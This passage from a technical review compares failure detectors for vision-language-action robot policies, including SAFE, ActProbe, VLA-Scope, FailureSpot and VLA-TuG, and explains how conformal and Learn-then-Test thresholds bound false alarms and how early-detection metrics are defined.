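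With the margin $m_r = 1$, this pushes the highest score in the failed run towards 1 and the highest in the successful run towards 0. The network can give its highest score to whichever moment in the failed run best distinguishes the two runs.

After 50 rounds of training, a second loss takes the step with the sharpest rise in score as the estimated onset. It penalizes the model unless the average score from that step onwards exceeds the average before it by a margin $m_o$. Suppose a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. The first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. The score rises most sharply at the third step, so that is the estimated onset. The average score is 0.15 before that step and 0.75 from it onwards. The difference is 0.6, so the second loss is zero if $m_o = 0.5$.

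In each simulated benchmark, the detector was trained on 210 runs of seven tasks, and the test on unseen tasks used 150 runs of three others. On the real robot, it was trained on 72 runs of three tasks, and the test on an unseen task used 40 runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, with an alarm at any time in a failed run counted as correct.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
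|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real kitchen items | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Hide-and-Seek was more accurate in nine of the ten comparisons. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, it also did better than a vision-language model that judged the camera images, with an average of 0.84 compared with 0.71. It took about a millisecond per step, while the vision-language model took 2.3 seconds.

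Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner labels. When they trained their own network with run-level labels, to separate every step of failed runs from every step of successful ones, balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0. Run-level labels probably reduce accuracy by less than this in general, because SAFE-MLP also uses them and was only about 4 and 5 points behind Hide-and-Seek in the same two settings. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from combining run-level labels with the loss function used in that test.

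### ActProbe: only the emitted actions

A VLA's internal features describe the scene as well as the policy's behaviour, so a detector can learn to recognise a particular kitchen where the policy tends to fail. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the actions that the policy outputs, so it can also monitor a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible.

The detector computes two numbers from each action chunk. One measures how much the new chunk contradicts the previous one where they overlap:

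$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-S)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-S-1} \big\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-S} - a_{t+i\mid t} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in each action, and $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action for time $t+i$ that the policy predicted at time $t$. The idea resembles STAC, but ActProbe uses the one chunk the policy already produces instead of sampling many. The other number is the overall size of the chunk, $\lVert A_t \rVert$, which is useful because oversized corrections often precede a failure.

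Whether a motion is oversized depends on the task, since opening a door takes larger movements than pressing a button. A recurrent network therefore receives an encoding of the language instruction at the start, then the two numbers and the elapsed time at every step. It has about 24,000 parameters and trains on up to 50 runs per task.

Huang and colleagues measured how well a detector's highest score in the first quarter of a run predicts failure. In the four combinations of policy and benchmark that included unseen tasks, ActProbe had a higher average ROC-AUC than SAFE-MLP only on the unseen tasks (73.8 per cent against 64.8). On seen tasks, ActProbe averaged 76.0 per cent and SAFE-MLP 76.5.

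Failed runs are longer, which can distort this measure as it can STAC's running total. The first quarter of a failed run contains more steps, so a score that simply rises with time would be higher for failures. ActProbe receives the elapsed time and SAFE-MLP adds up its outputs, so both could benefit from this effect, but the comparison doesn't measure by how much.

Like SAFE, ActProbe uses run-level labels. Huang and colleagues compared these with labels that rise gradually from 0 to 1 over a failed run. In six comparisons, the gradual labels made little consistent difference to predictions from the first quarter of a run, but for predictions from the first half, they raised ROC-AUC every time, by 2 to 8 points. This fits the annotated failure onsets. Most failures have not begun in the first quarter, so the detector has to forecast them, and the run's outcome is a reasonable target. By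 halfway, many mistakes have happened, and labels that give more weight to later steps help the detector recognise them.

### VLA-Scope: the kind of shift

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) also identifies why a scene is unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks under seven kinds of change, affecting the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting pose. Of the 1,400 altered runs, 649 failed. The failure rate ranged from 27.5 per cent for a new object layout to 77.5 per cent for a changed camera.

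One linear classifier uses the first image and the instruction to decide whether the scene is altered, and another identifies the kind of change, which it does correctly in 91 per cent of altered scenes. A third then predicts failure from 53 numbers, updated after every action:

- seven indicate the predicted kind of change
- fourteen summarise the size and variability of the actions so far, including how often the gripper switches
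- 32 summarise the VLA's internal features, averaged over the run from the tenth step.

The third model is a logistic regression, so each number adds its value times a fixed coefficient to the log-odds of failure. In training, every step is labeled with the final outcome of its run, but each run gets the same total weight.

Zhu and colleagues held out one task at a time and retrained ActProbe and SAFE on the same runs. They compared the detectors after a fixed number of actions, before any run had ended, so neither detector could benefit from differences in run length.

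| Detector | ROC-AUC after 30 actions | ROC-AUC after 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| ActProbe | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| SAFE-MLP | 72.9% | 80.6% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 68.7% | 74.1% |

ActProbe led SAFE-MLP by less than one point after 60 actions, compared with nine points on unseen tasks in ActProbe's own evaluation. The two evaluations used different policies and tasks, so the fixed number of actions may explain only part of the difference in its lead.

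VLA-Scope's internal features contributed more than its knowledge of the shift. Without the internal features, ROC-AUC after 60 actions fell to 79.1 per cent, only 1.5 points above the 77.6 per cent achieved without knowledge of the shift either. Engineers also have to know the possible kinds of shift in advance and collect runs with each.

A detector can rank runs well and still give unusable alarms. VLA-Scope's score was above a threshold of 0.5 after exactly 60 actions in 12.5 per cent of successful runs, but it had crossed that threshold at least once by then in 50.7 per cent. An operator who stopped the robot at the first alarm would interrupt about half of all successful runs.

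### General signs of trouble or difficult tasks

A detector can score well without recognising any mistake. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of runs of two tasks, one that fails 90 per cent of the time and one that fails 10 per cent of the time. If it only identifies the task and scores every run of the harder one higher, its ROC-AUC over all runs is 90 per cent. This shortcut doesn't help on a new task, but run-level labels encourage it because the first image often reveals the task, and the task predicts the outcome.

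The drop from seen to unseen tasks therefore gives some indication of how much a detector relies on such knowledge. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the detector based on the spread of sampled actions, which involves no training on particular tasks, lost half a point, while SAFE-MLP lost 3.4 points and logpZO lost 8.7. In the evaluation by Huang and colleagues, SAFE-MLP lost nearly 12 points and ActProbe lost about two. SAFE stays well above chance on unseen tasks, so it evidently learns something that transfers, but part of its accuracy is specific to the training tasks.

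Changing the labels only sometimes reduces this dependence. Hide-and-Seek nearly eliminated the gap between seen and unseen tasks on LIBERO-10, but on VLABench it lost 14 points on unseen tasks, nearly the same as SAFE-MLP. Changing the input has a clearer effect. When Huang and colleagues added the gripper's position and velocity to ActProbe with OpenVLA, first-quarter ROC-AUC fell by 3 points on seen tasks and by more than 10 on unseen ones. The drop may have been larger on unseen tasks because positions reveal where the objects in a particular task are.

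Even ActProbe's signals depend on the task. In a test on five categories of household tasks, its average ROC-AUC was 77 per cent with the correct instruction and 75 per cent with an instruction from another task in the same category. With an instruction from a different category, it fell to 57 per cent, below the 67 per cent of a version given no instruction. The detector thus learned different standards for different kinds of task, which help it on new tasks that resemble familiar ones but hurt it on others.

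In VLA-Scope's experiments, adding the instruction to a linear model of the actions lowered ROC-AUC on held-out tasks from 77.5 to 65.7 per cent. With only nine training tasks, the model could probably use the instruction to memorise which of them failed often. The kind of shift does not have this problem because every kind occurs in both the training tasks and the held-out task. It still works partly as a measure of difficulty, since it predicts failure with a ROC-AUC of 67 per cent before the robot has moved.

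Most of these tests also use "unseen" narrowly, to mean that the detector had no runs of the held-out tasks. Developers had already fine-tuned the policies on LIBERO, and Park and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on demonstrations of all eight real tasks. SAFE was originally meant to monitor VLAs on tasks that are also new to the policy, where success rates of 30 to 60 per cent are typical. A policy that misunderstands a new instruction may reach smoothly for the wrong object, and its internal features and actions may look much like those from a successful run.

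Detectors did poorly in the hardest transfer test so far. Huang and colleagues trained and calibrated them on a simulated arm, then applied them to recordings of a real humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe judged 11 of the 24 runs correctly, SAFE-MLP 5, and a single-sample version of STAC 1. Either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right in at least 12 runs. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the result as successful transfer because ActProbe did best.

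## Setting the alarm threshold and what it guarantees

A failure detector outputs a score, and engineers must decide how high it can rise before the robot stops. If they choose this threshold by eye, they won't know how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. Conformal prediction sets the threshold by a rule that limits the rate of false alarms, but this limit relies on an assumption that often fails in deployment.

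### The highest score of each successful run

A successful run contains a false alarm if the score exceeds the threshold at any moment, so only the run's highest score matters. Engineers record $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the detector, and sort their highest scores, or peaks, from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the peak with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

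This method is called *split conformal prediction* because it keeps the calibration runs separate from the training data.

Huang and colleagues calibrated their surgical detector, FoMo-FD, with 19 successful runs per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. If a twentieth successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run exceeds the threshold with probability 1/20. This argument works however the detector computes its score.

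A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 successful runs. With 18, the threshold would be the nineteenth peak, which does not exist, so it has to be infinite. A 1 per cent target needs at least 99 runs.

The calculation uses whole runs because consecutive images are nearly identical, so hundreds of time steps are not hundreds of independent samples. A limit on false alarms per step would also be too weak. If a run had 20 independent steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 64 per cent of successful runs would contain at least one. Agia also calibrates STAC on whole runs. STAC's running total never falls, so its peak is its final value.

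The 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set of 19 runs can be higher. There is about a 14 per cent chance ($0.9^{19}$) that all 19 come from the lower-scoring 90 per cent of successful runs, in which case the true rate is above 10 per cent. FoMo-FD's two false alarms with the wrist camera both came from the 20 successful ring-placing runs, which is compatible with the guarantee. The bound applies to each camera separately, so if either of two cameras can trigger an alarm, the guaranteed limit is 10 per cent.

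### A threshold that varies over the run

Römer and colleagues call a constant threshold based on peak scores simple but conservative. Suppose a successful run usually scores about 1 while the arm approaches a cup and about 5 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold has to be high enough, perhaps 7, to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so a score of 3 during the approach raises no alarm even though it is very unusual there.

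*Functional conformal prediction* treats the scores of a run as a curve and builds a band around the normal curve. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a detector for long manipulation tasks, gives the steps. From successful runs, it computes the mean score $\mu_t$ and the typical spread $\sigma_t$ at each time $t$. It then finds the largest deviation of each run $i$ from the mean, measured in units of the spread:

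$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A high quantile $\hat q$ of these deviations sets the threshold, $\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$. In the example, suppose the spread is 0.2 during the approach and 1 during the grasp, with $\hat q = 2.5$. The threshold is then 1.5 during the approach and 7.5 during the grasp, so a score of 3 during the approach triggers an alarm. Each run still contributes only its largest deviation, so the bound covers the whole run.

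The guarantee depends on how the threshold is calculated. *Foresight* computes the mean and the deviations from the same runs, which makes those runs look slightly more normal than a new one would. Park and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean from one group of successful runs and the deviations from another. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the objects in a scene as a graph, uses the plain quantile without the "+1" in the rank formula, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 runs and a 5 per cent target, the plain quantile is the nineteenth-lowest value, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5 per cent.

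A band does not always improve detection. With the wrist camera, using a band instead of a constant threshold lowered FoMo-FD's detection rate from 95.6 to 87.5 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 2.5 per cent to zero. For action-chunk entropy, the constant threshold detected 29.4 per cent of failures with no false alarms, while the band detected 10 per cent and raised false alarms in 17.5 per cent of successful runs.

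### The bound covers false alarms only

Both methods bound the probability that a new successful run will raise an alarm, if that run is exchangeable with the successful runs used for calibration, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. Independent runs under identical conditions meet this requirement. It fails if, for example, nineteen runs are recorded in a laboratory and the twentieth in a home kitchen, because the last run differs systematically from the others.

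Even when the assumption holds, the bound does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The detectors that Huang and colleagues calibrated with the same rule and the same 5 per cent target caught between 1.6 and 95.6 per cent of failures. Calibration uses only successful runs, so it cannot distinguish a detector that recognises failures from one that produces random numbers.

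### Testing both error rates

To bound missed failures as well, engineers need failed runs in the calibration set. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that uses a VLA's internal features. It sets the detector's threshold with *Learn-then-Test*, a statistical procedure that can check several requirements at once. Here the requirements are a false-positive rate of at most α and an early true-positive rate, the share of failures flagged at or before their onset, of at least β.

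The procedure tests 181 candidate thresholds. For each, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold violated one of the targets. Suppose the calibration set contains 80 successful runs and α is 20 per cent. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 20 per cent would produce 16 false alarms on average, and six or fewer with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A similar calculation on the failed runs tests the early-detection target. The procedure uses the larger of the two probabilities, so a threshold passes only if the evidence supports both targets.

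With so many candidates, some could pass by luck. The procedure therefore starts at 40 points in the list and moves from each through neighbouring thresholds until one fails. Dividing the total permitted error of 10 per cent among the 40 starting points leaves 0.25 per cent for each. In the example, which has 80 successful runs, a threshold can pass with six false alarms but not with seven. If the target false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, it could pass with only one.

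If several thresholds pass, VLA-TuG uses the one with the highest early true-positive rate on the calibration set. If none passes, it selects none, so engineers learn before deployment that the detector and data cannot support their targets. With probability at least 90 per cent, every threshold that passes meets both targets on runs exchangeable with the calibration runs.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the training, calibration and testing 14 times on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, holding out new tasks, new combinations of familiar elements or entire skills. Each calibration set had between 158 and 209 runs. The table compares Learn-then-Test with conformal thresholds based on the highest score. The percentages show how often each method met the false-alarm target. Those for Learn-then-Test exclude the repetitions in which it abstained.

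| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Certified by Learn-then-Test | Learn-then-Test, unseen tasks | Highest score, seen tasks | Highest score, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | 57% | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
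| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 71% | 0% |

Learn-then-Test thus abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions for targets of 15 per cent or more, and in all 14 at 10 per cent. On seen tasks, the false-alarm and early-detection targets held in every certified repetition. On unseen tasks, the early-detection targets held in 57 to 90 per cent of certified repetitions. For targets of 15 per cent or more, functional conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target in 50 to 79 per cent of repetitions on seen tasks and in 0 to 29 per cent on unseen ones.

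Podolinsky and colleagues argue that conformal thresholds can give a false sense of safety. This is clearly true on unseen tasks, but the results on seen tasks match the theory. A conformal threshold controls the average false-alarm rate, so the rates in individual repetitions should fall on both sides of the target. On seen tasks, the average rates were 9.3 per cent for the 10 per cent target, 19.2 for 20 and 25.1 for 25.

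Learn-then-Test keeps to its false-alarm target better on unseen tasks mainly because its rate on seen tasks is well below that target. With a 20 per cent target, its average false-alarm rate was 10.4 per cent on seen tasks and 15.5 per cent on unseen ones, and it detected 37 per cent of unseen failures early. A highest-score threshold with a 10 per cent target gave almost the same results, at 9.3, 15.6 and 35.3 per cent respectively. An engineer could therefore get much of the same protection by giving this conformal method a stricter target, but would not get Learn-then-Test's bound on missed failures or its warning that the data are insufficient.

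Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks. The 14 repetitions use only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends rather than precise rates.

### How often an alarm is right

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know the probability that the run will fail. This depends on the detector's two error rates and on how often the policy fails. Let π be the share of runs that fail. A run fails and triggers an alarm with probability π × TPR, where TPR is the share of failed runs flagged at any time. It succeeds and triggers an alarm with probability (1 − π) × FPR. By Bayes' rule,

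$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} .$$

Suppose that 5 per cent of runs fail, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of failed runs and 10 per cent of successful ones. Of 1,000 runs, 50 fail, and 40 of these trigger an alarm. The other 950 succeed, but 95 of them also trigger an alarm. So 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 4.2 per cent.

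Bounding both of a detector's error rates also gives a lower bound on this probability. Every early detection is a detection, so TPR is at least β, and engineers can substitute β for TPR and α for FPR in the formula. For VLA-TuG, the resulting lower bound was between 58 and 71 per cent, depending on the targets. It held in every certified repetition on seen tasks and in 70 to 100 per cent of certified repetitions on unseen tasks.

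Those figures depend on the policy failing very often. In the LIBERO-X data, 58 per cent of runs failed, so even random alarms would be right 58 per cent of the time. With a false-alarm target of 20 per cent and an early-detection target of 35 per cent, the guarantee was that at least 71 per cent of alarms would be correct. For a policy that fails in 5 per cent of runs, the same targets guarantee only 8 per cent. As developers improve a policy, alarms from an unchanged detector become less likely to be correct.

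### A probability instead of an alarm

A monitor can also output a probability and leave the threshold to whoever acts on it. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) estimates the chance that a system controlled from images will be safe a fixed number of steps later. The test systems were a simulated racing car, which had to stay on the track, and a pole balanced on a cart, which had to stay within 6 degrees of vertical. The paper calls such estimates *calibrated* if, for example, the system turns out to be safe about 90 per cent of the time when the predicted chance of safety is 90 per cent.

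A neural network produces a raw score from recent images, and a standard statistical correction turns the score into a probability of safety. To bound the remaining error, Mao and colleagues sort predictions on held-out data into bins of equal size. They draw many random samples from each bin and compare the average predicted probability in each sample with the share of moments that were actually safe. The error bound for each bin is a high quantile of these differences.

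The average bound was 0.022 for the car and 0.0041 for the pole, so a predicted chance of 0.90 for the car would typically mean between about 0.88 and 0.92. This range describes the average over a bin, and a particular moment in that bin may be much more dangerous. Because the samples all come from the same held-out data, their variation does not show how much a new track would differ. However, the intervals did contain more than 95 per cent of the errors in one plotted test on separate data.

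In earlier tests, predicting safety directly from images worked better over long horizons than forecasting future images with a world model and then judging them. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, report that forecasting worked better over long horizons with newer world models, and they added small physical racing cars to the tests. When the images change, their system also adapts the network that judges the forecasts, without labels, by adjusting it to give more confident answers on the new images. This reduced the share of unsafe situations that the network judged safe, but the adjustment does not check whether the confident answers are correct.

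### Recalibrating when conditions change

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why exchangeability fails after deployment, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured how far coverage can fall as a result, using a world model's prediction errors on recorded movements of a physical robot. After a change in how often the robot took certain actions, a limit that had covered 90 per cent of the errors covered only 55 to 56 per cent.

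Giving more weight to calibration data that resembled the new conditions restored the intended coverage but widened the limits. The weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish old data from new. For an alarm, wider limits mean a higher threshold and probably more missed failures. Reweighting can correct for actions that have become more common, but not for a situation that never occurred in the calibration data.

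Engineers can also create the expected changes before deployment. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran VLAs with extra objects in the scene and reworded instructions, then added these runs to SAFE's training and calibration data. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0-FAST on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81. For π0 it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always raising an alarm would have scored 0.73. These scores are averages over nine false-alarm targets from 10 to 90 per cent, so they do not show whether any one target held. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore formal exchangeability.

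Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, keep adjusting the threshold τ during deployment. After each successful run, they apply

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[M > \tau] - \alpha\big),$$

where $M$ is the run's highest score, between 0 and 1, and the bracket $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. The two changes balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm.

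This update bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming exchangeability. After $N$ successful runs with $F$ false alarms, the threshold has moved by η(F − αN) in total. It cannot move by more than 1 + η, because it falls when it is above every possible score and rises when it is below them all. The observed false-alarm rate therefore differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηN), which is 21/N here. The rate could still be as high as 31 per cent after 100 successful runs and about 12 per cent after 1,000. Adaptive conformal filtering relies on the same kind of long-run bound.

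The bound is cumulative, so false alarms can cluster just after a change. It also holds when the score cannot tell failed runs from successful ones. On recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms, the chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful run of the same task was 62 per cent on the original task, but fell to 54 per cent after a switch to another task or version of the policy. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change which runs score higher. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the detector's last layer after every run, using the run's outcome, which raised the post-switch figure to 66 per cent. In simulation, refitting improved the ranking in four of five test suites, and false alarms stayed near the target except when two changes happened at once.

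Both updates require the outcome of each run. In the tests, every run continued to its end whether or not the detector raised an alarm. If an operator stops the robot at each alarm, nobody learns which of those runs would have succeeded. The only successes available for the updates would then be runs without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold, so the detector would raise more and more alarms.

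## How often the alarm comes before the failure

The most common measures of failure detection count an alarm as a success whether it comes two seconds before a robot drops a cup or two seconds after, even though only the earlier alarm can save the cup.

### What the usual measures leave out

Run-level ROC-AUC compares the highest score in each failed run with the highest score in each successful one. Suppose a detector's score never exceeds 0.2 in a successful run, and in a failed run it stays at 0.1 until the cup hits the floor, then jumps to 0.9. The ROC-AUC is 100 per cent, although no alarm came in time to help.

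FIPER's tests report detection time as a share of the maximum run length, regardless of when the failure began. If the limit is 60 seconds, a detection time of 0.3 means an alarm at 18 seconds. That alarm is six seconds late if a cup fell at 12 seconds, and 22 seconds early if it fell at 40. The first-quarter ROC-AUC that Huang and colleagues used for ActProbe comes closer to measuring prediction, because most mistakes happen after the first quarter. But if a cup falls in the first few seconds, an alarm after the fall still improves the score.

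A direct measure needs the failure onset $t_{\text{fail}}$ of every failed run. If $t_{\text{det}}(h)$ is the time of the first alarm at threshold $h$, the early true-positive rate is

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) = P\big(t_{\text{det}}(h) \le t_{\text{fail}} \,\big|\, \text{the run fails}\big).$$

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in nine of ten failed runs, but only three of those alarms come at or before the onset of failure. Its true-positive rate is 90 per cent, and its early true-positive rate is 30 per cent.

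A lower threshold brings alarms forward but also adds false ones. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore average the early rate over all false-positive rates up to 40 per cent, because they consider detectors with more false alarms impractical:

$$A_{\text{early}} = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(\text{FPR})\; d\,\text{FPR}.$$

A perfect detector scores 100%. A detector that raises the alarm at the first step of randomly chosen runs flags equal shares of failed and successful runs, so it scores 20%. Alarms that come too late can lower the score below 20%.

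### Who decides when the failure began

Suppose a gripper closes just beside a cup at 8 seconds and an operator stops the robot at 10 seconds. In nine out of ten successful runs, the robot has grasped the cup by 11 seconds. An alarm at 9.5 seconds is 1.5 seconds late if the failure starts at the missed grasp, half a second early if it starts when the operator stops the robot, and 1.5 seconds early if it starts at the 11-second deadline taken from the successful runs.

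Researchers use all of these conventions. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, inspected each run frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation from the task. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a rule in the simulator that sets the onset at the earlier of two times: when the robot last drops the object, or when 90 per cent of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches. The second time can fall well after the actual mistake, which makes alarms look more timely.

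For VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the onset of each failure in the videos. The model first estimated when the mistake that caused the failure became apparent, then refined the estimate on a slowed clip. If there was no single mistake, it marked when a human operator would take over. If the robot behaved sensibly but was too slow, the onset was the end of the run, so any alarm counted as early. Such runs made up less than 3 per cent of failures in every data set.

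These labels cost about one cent per failed run, whereas few laboratories could spare the time for people to inspect thousands of runs frame by frame. But human labels can be more detailed. Ma and colleagues also marked when a robot recovered from a mistake. If a robot misses a cup, tries again and succeeds, an alarm after the miss is reasonable, but a run-level false-positive rate counts it as false.

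### FailureSpot: labelling moments instead of runs

FailureSpot is designed to identify which moments of a run belong to a failure using few human labels. Ma and colleagues recorded 500 runs on LIBERO-10 for each of three VLAs. π0 succeeded in 81.4 per cent of its runs, π0-FAST in 61.4 per cent and OpenVLA in 53.8 per cent.

The detector is a small network that takes the VLA's internal features as input. Ma and colleagues first train it on approximate labels, which they compute from the size of the commanded movements and the disagreement between successive action chunks. They then calculate how uncertain the detector is about each run and have a person label only the most uncertain ones. This *active learning* stage used 15 per cent of the runs from three training tasks, or about 22 runs. The other seven tasks served as unseen tasks.

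The table gives ROC-AUC on these unseen tasks for the better of FailureSpot's two network types. Step-level ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen moment after the onset scores higher than a randomly chosen normal moment.

| Policy | FailureSpot, steps | Best other detector, steps | FailureSpot, runs | Best other detector, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 76.6% (SAFE-MLP) | 81.8% | 69.5% (ActProbe) |
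| π0-FAST | 85.8% | 83.9% (STAC) | 82.6% | 81.1% (logpZO) |
| OpenVLA | 66.5% | 67.7% (SAFE-LSTM) | 56.1% | 58.5% (ActProbe) |

The large improvement is thus specific to π0. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method does less well with OpenVLA because it outputs one action at a time, so OpenVLA's successive predictions never overlap and cannot conflict.

The approximate labels are unreliable even for π0. A detector trained only on them had a step-level ROC-AUC of 30.7 per cent on unseen tasks, which is worse than guessing, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and its successive chunks are then consistent with each other. Pretraining on these labels still helped, since the same type of network trained on an equal number of human labels without pretraining reached only 61.8 per cent. Presumably the network learned useful distinctions in pretraining, and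 the human labels then corrected which side of each distinction meant failure.

A high step-level score does not show that a detector gives warning before a failure. Suppose a run lasts 26 seconds and goes wrong at 10 seconds. A detector whose score stays low for the first two seconds of the failure and is high for the rest misses an eighth of the failure. Its step-level ROC-AUC is still about 94 per cent, although its alarm comes two seconds late. A detector that raised its score five seconds before the mistake would have a lower ROC-AUC, because those five seconds are labelled "normal".

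Ma and colleagues also report that, at its most accurate setting, FailureSpot's average alarm comes before the average onset of failure. But some alarms can still be late. If two failures begin at 20 and 80 per cent of the run and their alarms come at 40 and 50 per cent, the average alarm comes before the average onset, but the first failure begins before its alarm. An unjustified alarm near the start of a failed run also makes the average alarm earlier.

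### VLA-TuG: training on the time before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues reason that images of a cup on the floor teach a detector to recognize a completed failure, which doesn't help it predict one. When training VLA-TuG, they therefore use only the steps of a failed run up to the onset of failure, and label all of them as failure.

At each query, the detector averages the VLA's internal features separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A recurrent network reads the resulting 6,144 numbers and outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type. This adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond policy call.

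The data consist of 3,180 simulated runs and 399 runs on a real arm. Of the simulated runs, 2,180 come from LIBERO-X with GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. The other 1,000 come from LIBERO-10 with GR00T and π0.5. These policies rarely failed on the original LIBERO-10 tasks, so half of the runs had an obstructed camera view. The table gives the early-detection area on unseen tasks, where random alarms at the first step would score 20. "New combinations" tasks combine familiar skills and objects in a new way.

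| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | Real arm, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | – |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – |
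| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – |

VLA-TuG has the clearest lead on new skills. It scored between 67 and 75 on seen tasks in simulation and 47.6 on seen tasks with the real arm, but it loses much of its early detection when the task is new. On unseen real tasks it is hardly better than random alarms at the first step, and its lead over SAFE-LSTM is meaningless. The standard deviation across the test splits was 11.6 for VLA-TuG and 18.8 for SAFE-LSTM. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one second later, SAFE-LSTM scored 26.8 and VLA-TuG scored 26.3.

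With a conformal threshold set for a 10 per cent false-alarm target, VLA-TuG flagged 53.4 per cent of failures on seen LIBERO-X tasks at or before their onset. On unseen tasks it flagged only 35.3 per cent in time, so about two-thirds of failures began without a warning.

### Why ActProbe, STAC and FailureSpot scored so much lower

In its own evaluation, ActProbe had an average first-quarter ROC-AUC of 73.8 per cent on unseen tasks, and a single-sample version of STAC reached 65 to 74 per cent. In the VLA-TuG comparison, the two methods' areas range from 13.6 to 36.4. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since guessing scores 50 on ROC-AUC and 20 on VLA-TuG's area measure. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions of equal width and every alarm comes before the failure begins, a ROC-AUC of 75 per cent corresponds to an area of about 50. The change of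 measure can therefore explain a drop from 75 to 50, but not to 14.

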